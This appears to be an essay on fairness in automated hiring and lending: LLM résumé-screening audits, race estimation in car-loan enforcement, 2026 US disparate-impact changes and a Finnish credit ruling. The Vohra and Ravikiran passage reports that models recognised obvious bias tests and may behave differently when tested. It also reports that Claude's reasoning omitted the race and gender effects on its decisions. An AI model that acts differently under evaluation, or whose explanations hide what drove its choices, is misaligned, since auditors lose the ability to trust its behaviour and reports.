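Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether instructions against bias still work in realistic prompts. They used 111 real CVs from information technology and four different warnings against discrimination. With short prompts, the interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by at most about two percentage points in the four open models they tested. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture. With text from Meta's careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

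The gap reached 15 points with some combinations of model, context and warning. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting Meta's phrases about diversity made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks read Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning about 63 CVs on which changing the candidate's apparent group had reversed the decision. None of it mentioned race or gender, so an employer cannot rely on a model's explanations to reveal this kind of bias.

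Gao and colleagues ran a larger audit with simpler prompts. They gave 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job advertisements. The candidates in each pair differed only in name. The gap between the groups depends only on the pairs in which the model gave different answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, so the gap was

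(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

Every later model either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation consists of a single model.

The gap can also understate how often a name matters. Llama 3.1 8B had the 3.0-point gap, but it gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of them. The answers favoured the Black-named candidate in about 2,180 of these pairs and the white-named one in about 1,460, so most of the reversals cancelled out. The 15% is more relevant to a definition that concerns each individual, provided that the names caused those reversals because of the groups they suggest.

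Perhaps almost any change to the text would have had the same effect. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of medical questions when they changed the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they reworded a sentence. They then compared people of different ages, races and genders in 70 hypothetical decisions. For two Llama 3.1 models, none of the 14 comparisons showed a significantly larger effect on the answers than a rewording of similar length did.

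Auditors should use such a control, but this version can miss bias because it measures the size of a change and not its direction. Rewording may help some applicants and harm others. If changing race moves the answers just as far but mostly in one direction, it creates a gap between groups. In the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the odds of a "yes", on average, by enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. Gao and colleagues' method does capture direction, because the reversals would split about evenly if names only added noise.

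*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vohra and Ravikiran made 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the callback gap was 0.2 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A candidate's place in a list affected the ranking at least as much as any demographic difference they measured.

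This is good evidence that changing only the name now has little effect in a simple prompt. It doesn't show that the problem Karvonen and Marks described has gone away, because Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts and only 12 basic profiles in each field. Models may also behave differently when a test is obvious. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them one profile under several names and later asked the purpose of the request, the models identified a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Disguising the test among candidates of varying quality reduced this to 2%, and the disguised rankings showed no significant gaps either.

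In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) changed more than the name. They wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, keeping each CV's work history, education and skills the same. The men's versions had male names and pronouns and words such as "decisive", while the women's had female names and pronouns and words such as "empathetic". Five older models, each playing two kinds of recruiter, estimated a suitable salary. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the men's versions in all ten combinations of model and recruiter. A further test on 300 CVs separated the effect of the names and pronouns from that of the descriptive words. Where the names and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest.

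This comes a little closer to a full counterfactual, since a person's sex may affect how they describe themselves. But a language model generated most of the descriptive wording, and no human raters checked it, so we can't infer from the experiment how large the effect would be for real men and women.

### When identical treatment is the mistake

All these audits count a difference between groups as a fault. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that treating groups identically is sometimes wrong. For example, a shop that bans headwear for staff may turn away an applicant who insists on a baseball cap, but it can't treat a hijab the same way, because American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religion. Similarly, a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates. Garg and colleagues had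 encountered a related problem with insults, since "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" are not equally offensive.

Wang and colleagues found that a model that ignored group differences could get a perfect score on 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks. They built eight new ones with 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that a model gets right. Contextual awareness is

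correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made in the second half)

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 of the 1,000 cases where it should, and also distinguishes in 200 cases where it should not. It scores 600/1,000 = 0.6 for difference awareness and 600/800 = 0.75 for contextual awareness. A model that always treated groups alike would pass every name test but score zero for difference awareness.

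They tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Prompts that told models to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness, even on factual questions. With such a prompt, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was.

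One of these prompts came from the same earlier study as one of Karvonen and Marks's warnings. An employer who adds such a warning may therefore fail to remove the gap it is targeting and also make the model worse at recognising differences that the law requires employers to respect.

The scores are less persuasive than the argument. Four of the benchmarks depend on values, such as whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, and a low score may reflect a different view of affirmative action. Wang and colleagues accept this and let users choose which benchmarks to apply. A low score on factual questions may reflect missing knowledge, so *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) leaves those questions out. Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports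 that Gemma 2 9B's difference awareness on the affirmative action questions ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 across 22 combinations of prompts. These problems don't affect the hijab example, where the law settles the answer.

### What each definition would ask of a screener

A screener that reads free text can often work out an applicant's race or sex even when no field states it. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave nine models CVs that had no names, listed the same language skills, and differed only in a passage about activities and interests. The models identified the intended ethnic or cultural background about 76% of the time. They were always right when the clues were explicit, and right between 9% and 69% of the time, depending on the model, when the clues were faint. The candidates' suitability scores differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100, so the models could infer a person's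 group without noticeably using it in their scores.

To test conditional demographic parity, an auditor would have to choose an explanatory variable, such as years of relevant experience, and extract it consistently from every application. The auditor would then compare each group's shortlisting rate among real applicants with the same experience. Name-changing audits can't do this because they give every group the same CVs. The screener that gave Maria 60 points would shortlist men and women at equal rates in such an audit, even if it shortlisted far fewer women from a real pool.

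Under fairness through awareness, two CVs that differ only in the name would normally be at distance zero, so the name test checks one small part of the Lipschitz condition. Two descriptions of the same career in different words should also be close together. If a harmless rewording turns an interview into a rejection, the screener has treated similar people differently, whatever their groups, so Yang and colleagues' control does not show that the screener is fair under this definition.

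Counterfactual fairness would be the hardest to satisfy. The employer would need a causal model of how group membership had shaped each applicant's education, jobs, employment gaps and perhaps choice of adjectives. Hardly anything on a CV is clearly free of that influence. The screener would also have to know or infer Maria's sex to make the correction she received.

Karvonen and Marks's own remedy works against such a correction. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks found the direction in those numbers that separates Black-associated from white-associated inputs, found another for gender, and moved the numbers for every CV to the midpoint along both. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points, even when the only clue to race was a historically Black college. But the screener can then no longer distinguish Maria from Mark, so it can't give her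 the extra 30 points.

### Auditing without a causal model

To trace how group membership affects a model's score through the contents of a CV, an auditor needs CVs in which qualifications vary between groups as they do in reality. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,884 CVs for five occupations from American population statistics, so that education and experience varied with sex and race roughly as they do among workers. They divided the effect of group membership on the score into a direct effect, an effect through qualifications, and an effect through names and addresses. In 6 of 120 cases the direct and indirect effects cancelled out, so the total effect showed no difference between the groups.

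The researchers also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the CV did not state the person's group, and concluded that the models had inferred it. This is puzzling because a model can infer sex only from something on the page, such as a first name, and the analysis already has a separate category for names. The "direct" effect may come from information that was lost when the researchers grouped detailed variables into broader categories. The results of a causal audit therefore depend on how the modeller divides the CVs into variables, even when the CVs are synthetic.

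The name test doesn't require a causal model of how race or sex has affected applicants' lives. The auditor writes two versions of a CV that differ only in the name, so a consistent difference in the software's answers shows that the name affected them. This can be evidence of disparate treatment, but names also suggest a person's income and social class, and the test can't separate the effects of these from the effect of race.

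Finding no difference establishes much less. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) points out that a program could pass automatically by deleting names before scoring, yet still penalise people for other signs of their group. An auditor can make the test more informative by using the employer's real prompt and by varying colleges and memberships as well as names. The result also depends on which answers the model is allowed to give. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two CVs, the selection rate for minority candidates appeared to be only 0.39 times that for Anglo candidates, but this difference disappeared once the models could declare a tie.

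An employer that knows or can estimate which groups its applicants belong to can also compare selection rates between groups. This would reveal a screener that passes every name test but shortlists few women.

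## Car loans in the United States: testing for discrimination without recorded race

American car lenders usually have no record of their customers' race and are not allowed to ask, which makes it difficult for them to compare groups. Mortgage lenders must collect this information so that regulators can monitor them. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* notes that for most other credit, lenders are expected under federal rules to be fair without collecting or using it.

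The car dealer can see the buyer, though, and helps set the price. The dealer sends the buyer's application to a lender, which quotes an interest rate based on the buyer's credit. The dealer can then add a markup and keep some of the extra interest. *FTC Hits the Brakes on Disparate Impact* (2026), an episode of the car finance podcast Moving the Metal, gives dealer markup as an example of a practice that could cost minority customers more on average without anyone intending it.

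### Estimating race from a surname and an address

To look for such gaps, regulators estimated borrowers' race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from census figures on the racial mix of people with a given surname, then uses Bayes' rule to adjust them for where the borrower lives:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / Σ P(race′ | surname) × P(place | race′), summed over every race′

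P(place | race) is the share of that group's members nationwide who live in the borrower's neighbourhood.

Suppose a borrower is called Harris and, leaving other groups aside, 40% of people with that surname are Black and 60% are white. Her neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The chance that she is Black is then

(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67%

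If the two neighbourhood figures were swapped, it would be 18%. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. It also assumes that people who take out car loans resemble their neighbours who don't.

In December 2013, the CFPB and the Justice Department used such estimates in a case against Ally, one of the country's largest car lenders. They alleged that Black borrowers had paid 0.29 percentage points more in dealer markup than white borrowers, Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers 0.22 points more, and Hispanic borrowers 0.20 points more. On a five-year loan of $20,000 at 5%, an extra 0.29 points costs about $160. The agencies objected to Ally's policy of letting dealers choose the markup and rewarding them for a higher one. Because the case rested on disparate impact, they did not have to show that Ally intended anyone to pay more because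 of race. Ally settled for $80 million in compensation and an $18 million penalty.

Critics disputed both the estimates and the comparison. If 300 borrowers each have a 67% chance of being Black, about 100 of them are white, and nobody can tell which, so some of the compensation could go to people outside the intended groups. Lenders also argued that markups vary for reasons such as the size and length of the loan. The agencies answered that the lender's own rate already reflected the borrower's credit risk. In terms of conditional demographic parity, the two sides disagreed about the explanatory variable, R. In 2018 Congress overturned the CFPB's guidance on these loans.

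Criticism of BISG has since become official policy. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, adopted in August 2026, calls the method "dodgy" and repeats a complaint about its "high error rates for racial minorities". The Commission objects that an agency relying on BISG must use names and addresses to infer that a disparity exists before it can treat that disparity as evidence of discrimination.

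### How a guess distorts the gap

Mistakes about individuals' race can make the gap between groups look too large or too small. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) worked out when each happens. The "unawareness" is that of an auditor who doesn't know people's race. The paper compares two ways of using the probabilities. One sorts borrowers into groups, for example by assigning everyone with at least an 80% chance of being Black to the Black group. The other splits each borrower between groups according to the probabilities, so Ms Harris counts as 67% of a Black borrower and 33% of a white one.

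An invented example shows how both can fail. Eastside and Westside each have 1,000 borrowers. Eastside's borrowers are 80% Black and 20% white, and Westside's are the reverse. The auditor knows only these percentages. In one scenario, dealers in Eastside charge everybody a markup of 1.2 points and dealers in Westside charge everybody 0.8. In the other, dealers in both places charge Black borrowers 1.2 points and white borrowers 0.8.

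| What the markup depends on | True gap between Black and white borrowers | Gap after sorting | Gap after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood only | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Race only | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Sorting counts everyone in Eastside as Black and everyone in Westside as white. This overstates the gap when prices depend on neighbourhood and understates it when they depend on race. Weighting gives the exact gap in the first scenario but little more than a third of it in the second.

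Chen and colleagues derived the size of the weighting error. For each group,

true average = weighted average + C / (the group's share of all borrowers)

where C is the average covariance between belonging to the group and the markup, among people with the same surname and address. It is positive if members of the group pay more than neighbours who look identical to the auditor. In the second scenario C for Black borrowers is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.064, and dividing by one half gives 0.128, which raises their weighted average from 1.072 to the true 1.2.

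Weighting is therefore least reliable when a dealer charges two neighbours differently because of their race, which everyone agrees is illegal. Chen and colleagues also tried both methods on mortgage applications, where they could check the results against recorded race. When they inferred race from location alone, sorting generally overestimated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold, while weighting tended to underestimate it. The critics of the Ally case were right that the estimates were uncertain, but that uncertainty alone cannot show that Ally's borrowers were overcompensated.

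### Which definitions can do without labels?

An auditor who has to estimate race can only estimate conditional demographic parity, and some choices of the conditioning variable R make that estimate less accurate. For example, if R is the neighbourhood, everyone in a comparison lives in the same area, so the auditor can use only surnames to distinguish Black borrowers from white ones.

Instead of guessing race, a trusted body could hold people's real answers and release only statistics with random noise added. Under differential privacy, replacing any one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, a published count of borrowers would typically be off by about one person, which hardly matters in a group of thousands but could matter a great deal in a group of eight. In *Measuring Database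 Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026) designed differentially private measures for demographic parity, conditional demographic parity and other fairness definitions. On five datasets, the noisy measures stayed close to the exact ones. Their method protects labels already collected, so it would not help a car lender unless the rules on collecting race changed.

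Fairness through awareness needs no race labels if the metric ignores race. A metric for car loans could put two borrowers at distance zero if the lender quoted them the same risk-based rate. They would then have to receive the same markup, which the lender could ensure by paying dealers a flat fee per loan. This would remove the kind of gap alleged against Ally without anyone estimating borrowers' race. It would not show whether the risk-based rate was unfair to a group, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* warns that treating individuals consistently can still leave disparities between groups.

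Of the three criteria, counterfactual fairness is the hardest to apply without recorded race. A lender could use it only at level 1, which allows only variables that race has not influenced, and a credit file contains few of those. If the lender used estimated race instead, some of the correction would go to the wrong people. Suppose a causal model implies that discrimination has lowered Black borrowers' credit scores by 30 points. A lender using the 67% estimate would restore only 20 of those points to Ms Harris if she is Black, and would also add 20 points to the score of a white neighbour with the same surname.

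The survey also describes methods based on John Rawls's principle of improving the position of the worst-off. These methods search for the group for which a model performs worst, without using data on race. But this group may consist mainly of unusual cases that the model gets wrong, and it may not correspond to a group the law protects.

### What the agencies changed in 2026

Federal agencies now have less reason to measure such gaps. The CFPB published its rule removing the "effects test" on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the Bureau received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them against the rule, and adopted it as proposed. This was the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulator had denied that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows disparate-impact claims.

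The legal argument is mostly about wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a discrimination statute covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to people's mindset, provided this fits the statute's purpose. The Fair Housing Act meets the wording requirement because it forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase and forbids a lender to "discriminate against" an applicant "on the basis of" race. The Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) concludes that the act covers only intentional discrimination. Intentional discrimination includes choosing a neutral characteristic as a stand-in for a protected one, as when an employer targets people with a certain pension status because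 they are likely to be older.

The opposite reading relies on what members of Congress wrote when they amended the statute in 1976, and on decades of practice by regulators and some lower courts. The same Office of Legal Counsel told the CFPB in 2018 that this reading was reasonable. At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law, but the Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024. The FTC argues that the old regulations therefore carry little weight, though by the same logic judges don't have to defer to the new regulation either.

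Two lawsuits may test this. The plaintiffs in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) include the housing group Rise Economy and two consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they filed it in Washington on 27 May, arguing that the Bureau acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority and skipped required procedures. They also dispute the appointment of its acting director. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the other suit on 29 October, and it is before a federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer reports that it challenges two further parts of the rule, one narrowing the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and the other prohibiting some programmes that direct credit to disadvantaged groups.

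The FTC's decision matters for car buyers because its recent discrimination cases were largely against car dealers. It settled with Napleton and Passport in 2022 and with Coulter in 2024. Asbury, another dealer group, refused to settle, and in 2025 the Commission dropped the discrimination count against it for lack of evidence of disparate treatment. According to the FTC's announcement, the Commission voted 2–0 to adopt its new policy and also agreed to modify compliance obligations for Napleton, Passport and an individual formerly associated with Coulter. The FTC will still bring disparate-treatment cases under the credit statute.

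In employment, the main federal guidance is the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, the source of the four-fifths rule. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment statute, has sent the White House a proposal for review that would withdraw guidelines on disparate impact.

### What remains in force

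Agencies cannot repeal the disparate impact provision of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that has less disparate impact but that the employer refuses to adopt.

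The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated 9 June, declares the EEOC's version of this test unconstitutional and proposes a narrower one. An employer would need to show only that the practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Tests, background checks and similar requirements would count as job-related unless the worker could show otherwise. Business necessity in law, like R in conditional demographic parity, determines which reasons may excuse a gap. The proposal would accept almost any plausible reason, which brings it close to fairness through unawareness.

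The opinion leaves Title VII unchanged and does not stop workers from suing, as Zheliabovskii points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026). Disparate-impact claims also remain available under the statutes on housing, age discrimination in employment and disability. A mortgage applicant may therefore be able to bring a claim under housing law. A car buyer has no equivalent statute and would have to persuade a court that the credit statute still covers disparate impact, or rely on state law.

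The FTC's policy expressly leaves state laws in place. Colorado passed the best-known state law on AI discrimination in 2024. The 2024 text required companies that used AI for important decisions, including lending, to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which covered unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. In 2025, legislators could not agree on amendments and postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, so the 2024 text shows the law's general idea but may not match a lender's present duties.

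### Using race to decide

Disparate treatment remains illegal under all of these readings, which is a problem for any fairness method that uses race to reach a decision. In explaining what the credit statute forbids, the Office of Legal Counsel reasons that if a lender ignores a protected characteristic, changing that characteristic would not change the decision. The name test uses the same counterfactual, leaving the borrower's income, address and credit history unchanged.

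A lender can comply with the statute by ignoring race and still fail counterfactual fairness. If it corrected credit scores with residuals, as Kusner and colleagues did with law school grades, it would be treating applicants differently by race. Setting separate thresholds for each race, or using a similarity metric that adds points for group membership, would also treat them differently by race.

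The Supreme Court made this kind of adjustment harder to defend in Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), which struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The ruling rests on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and on a statute covering institutions that receive federal money, so it does not directly govern an ordinary car lender. But the Court rejected a premise that the residual method needs. It allowed universities to consider an applicant's own account of how race affected their life, provided they judged the applicant as an individual. A law school could therefore read an essay by Dana, the invented applicant, about the schools she attended, but it could hardly subtract the average score of Black women from hers.

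Credit law has had an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders design loans for disadvantaged groups. The CFPB's new rule bars some of these programmes. On 25 August 2026, seven federal agencies withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged lenders to create such programmes, according to the credit union regulator (NCUA, 2026).

Comparing markups by estimated race does not raise the same objection, because the auditor makes no decisions about borrowers, but acting on the results can. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would lose such a suit. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, saying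 that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the opinion. Under the opinion's version of the Title VII test, an employer risks liability if it refuses an equally effective alternative with a smaller racial gap, but would seem to be altering the racial balance on purpose if it adopts the alternative because of the smaller gap. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the memo complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintended bias.

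### The argument over disparate impact

Opponents of disparate-impact liability mainly fear quotas. They argue that if any statistical gap can lead to a lawsuit, firms can protect themselves only by balancing their numbers by race, which is itself discrimination. They also argue that such gaps are everywhere. The FTC quotes the legal scholar Gail Heriot, who has offered $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who can name a job qualification that mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group. She says she has not had to pay. Opponents add that many gaps begin outside the firm, and that a finding of discrimination brands people who intended no harm as racist.

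The law has never treated a gap between groups as enough for liability, and Heriot's wager shows that it cannot be enough. In Griggs, Duke Power lost because its diploma and test requirements were not significantly related to doing the job. The FTC replies that the business-necessity defence gives little protection in practice, and that many employers behave as though they had no defence. If so, that is a good reason to strengthen it. The evidence the FTC cites comes largely from judges and legal commentators rather than from studies of what employers do.

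Supporters argue that without disparate-impact liability, needless barriers would remain because nobody could prove a discriminatory motive. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) lists unnecessary degree requirements, credit checks, limits on commuting distance and AI reviews of CVs among policies that keep out qualified workers. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, argued in 2020 that direct evidence of discriminatory intent is hard to find and that the spread of machine learning makes disparate-impact analysis more important. EEOC commissioner Kalpana Kotagal has made a similar point about biased AI hiring tools, according to Epstein Becker Green.

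The FTC answers that judges have decades of experience in seeing through pretexts. That experience helps when someone is hiding a motive. But the model that took 40 points off every northern applicant's score was fitted to a pattern in the bank's files, and if nobody chose the postcode because of race, there is no pretext to expose. Intent-based law would leave those applicants without a remedy even if a different model could predict repayment equally well without the postcode. This seems to me the strongest reason for keeping some form of disparate-impact liability for automated decisions.

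Quotas are less of a concern for dealer markups, because a lender can remove the racial gap by paying every dealer the same fee, without counting anyone by race. The objection to the measurements is more serious, and it still applies if the law considers only intent, because the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that a disparity can be evidence of intentional discrimination. If a dealer charges Black buyers more than white buyers with the same credit because of their race, that is disparate treatment under any reading of the statute, but no buyer can detect it from a single contract. Someone has to compare many contracts by race, and for car loans that still requires estimating the buyers' race.

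## A refused credit application in Finland: what European law asks for

In July 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. He was able to turn this one refusal into a successful discrimination case, which an American car buyer could not do with a single contract. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman called it the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending, according to Equinet, a network of European equality bodies.

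When the man asked for a reason, the company first replied that it did not have to give one, then that a scoring service had rated him using statistics, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*. He had no payment defaults on record, so the service scored him on his sex, age, first language and place of residence. It awarded points based on how common bad credit records were in each group, so men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. Neither the company nor the service looked at his income. If he had been a woman, or had spoken Swedish as his first language, he would have got the credit.

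The National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal banned the practice on 21 March 2018 and set a fine of €100,000, payable only if the company disobeyed. Svea Ekonomi objected that no outside body should define its credit criteria. It said it would appeal but never did.

### What the Tribunal allowed a lender to consider

The Tribunal accepted that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim. It then examined the inputs one by one, and Sargeant and Magnusson set out its reasoning in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*:

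| Input | The Tribunal's view |
|---|---|
| Income, spending, debts, assets, employment | Relevant to whether this person can repay |
| Sex | EU law forbids its use as an actuarial factor in financial services |
| First language | Divides people along ethnic lines without a compelling reason |
| Place of residence | The lender had no evidence that an area's average predicts one resident's ability to repay |
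| Age | Not acceptable here, but possibly acceptable for young people with little credit history |

In effect, the Tribunal chose the explanatory variable, R, which the definition of conditional demographic parity leaves open.

The Tribunal also said that a lender must assess the applicant's own finances and credit behaviour, and may not rely solely on models built from other people's behaviour. Its list of acceptable inputs suggests that a lender may still use statistics to interpret facts about the applicant's finances, but not to replace those facts. A literal reading would rule out almost any credit score, since even a model that links income to default is built from other people's behaviour. In April 2026 the Finnish financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2026), reported that some credit institutions had still not checked their scoring criteria against equality law.

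### Which definitions the score violated

Sargeant and Magnusson conclude that the score violated conditional demographic parity because it ranked Finnish and Swedish speakers differently even when their legitimate features were the same. This was almost inevitable, since the score included points for language and none for income.

They also propose a definition of their own, conditional estimation parity. It concerns a model's error, which is the predicted chance of default minus the true chance. Among people with the same legitimate features, the average error must be the same in every group:

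E[predicted risk − true risk | R = r, A = a] = E[predicted risk − true risk | R = r], for every r and a

E means the average. Sargeant and Magnusson reason that the Tribunal recognised no legitimate difference in creditworthiness between the two language groups, so the difference in their scores must be error.

That reasoning is harder to apply to sex, where conditional demographic parity describes the law better. Suppose that among applicants with the same income and payment record, 6% of men and 4% of women default. A model that predicts exactly these rates makes no error, so it satisfies estimation parity, but it treats men worse because they are men. A model that predicts 5% for everyone violates estimation parity, because its prediction is one percentage point too low for men and one too high for women, but the ban on using sex requires it. Sargeant and Magnusson avoid this problem by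 treating the ban as a reason to leave sex out of the "true" process behind repayment, but then "true risk" no longer means how often people default.

The score also fails counterfactual fairness, and showing this requires almost no causal model. A man's sex has no effect on his age or first language, and probably little on whether he lives in the countryside. If he had been a woman, he would have submitted nearly the same application with only the entry for sex changed, and the result would have been different. Under fairness through awareness, a metric based on the inputs the Tribunal considered acceptable would put a man and a woman with the same finances at distance zero, but the score could still accept her and reject him.

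### Direct or indirect?

Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* describes the ruling as a finding of *direct* multiple discrimination. Wachter and colleagues had expected direct discrimination by automated systems to be rare and indirect discrimination to be widespread. Sargeant and Magnusson think many researchers mistakenly expect this because they assume that European law works like American law. In Britain, direct discrimination can occur even when the protected attribute is not among the inputs, if one of the criteria used corresponds exactly to it. For example, British courts have treated a state retirement age that differed for men and women as a stand-in for sex.

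A postcode where 90% of the residents belong to one group would not meet that standard, so the bank that took 40 points off every northern application would probably face a claim of indirect discrimination. In a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2023), Langenbucher argues that such hard cases, which used to be rare, will become normal in algorithmic lending. The Finnish case cannot show which type is more common, because an investigator could see the discrimination by reading the list of inputs, and cases like that are the most likely to reach a tribunal.

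A firm can justify indirect discrimination by showing that its rule is a necessary and proportionate means to a legitimate aim, but direct discrimination is lawful only where legislation specifically allows it. Statistics about groups matter most in indirect cases, where the claimant has to show that a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage.

### The EU Court's comparison

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its preferred method for measuring that disadvantage in *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a case about a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. The Court said the best approach was to compare the proportions of men who could and could not meet the requirement with the same proportions for women. Wachter and colleagues call this the Court's "gold standard".

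The same gap can seem larger when measured by failure rates than by success rates. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, a difference the Court considered relatively small. Women's success rate was 11% lower than men's, but their failure rate was 38% higher (31.1% against 22.6%).

The Court has not followed its own method consistently. In *Gerster*, a case about promotion in the Bavarian civil service, it relied on the fact that women made up 87% of part-time workers, without examining the workers who benefited from the rule. Looking only at the people a rule disadvantages can hide discrimination. If a firm hires only white men, the applicants it rejects may be so varied that no protected group stands out among them.

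Wachter and colleagues found that the Court's language often implies a majority test, which they call negative dominance. Under this test, a rule is discriminatory only if the protected group makes up more than half of the people it disadvantages and less than half of those it favours. The test grew out of sex discrimination cases, in which the two groups were about the same size. To show what happens when group sizes differ, they imagine two companies that each disadvantage every member of a protected group, for example by denying them a bonus. They then consider how many other employees each company must also disadvantage before its decision no longer looks discriminatory under the test.

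| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 55 women, 55 men | 10 Black, 100 white |
| Protected employees denied the bonus | 55 | 10 |
| Others it must deny to have equal rates | All 55 men | All 100 white employees |
| Others it must deny to pass the majority test | All 55 men | 10 white employees |

Company B can therefore pay the bonus to 90 white employees and no Black ones, because Black employees are only half of the 20 people who miss out, not a majority. The smaller a minority is, the less the test protects it. A company could even escape a finding about women by dividing them into Black women, white women, Asian women and so on, until no subgroup was a majority of the people it had disadvantaged.

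### A measurement for the judge

Wachter and colleagues propose that courts look at conditional demographic disparity instead. For each value of the explanatory variable R, it compares the protected group's share of refusals with its share of acceptances. There is a disparity when

P(A = 1 | Ŷ = 0, R = r) > P(A = 1 | Ŷ = 1, R = r)

where A = 1 marks the protected group. Suppose 500 men and 500 women with similar finances apply to a lender, which accepts 200 of the men and 300 of the women. Men make up 60% of the refusals and 40% of the acceptances, so there is a disparity of 20 points against them.

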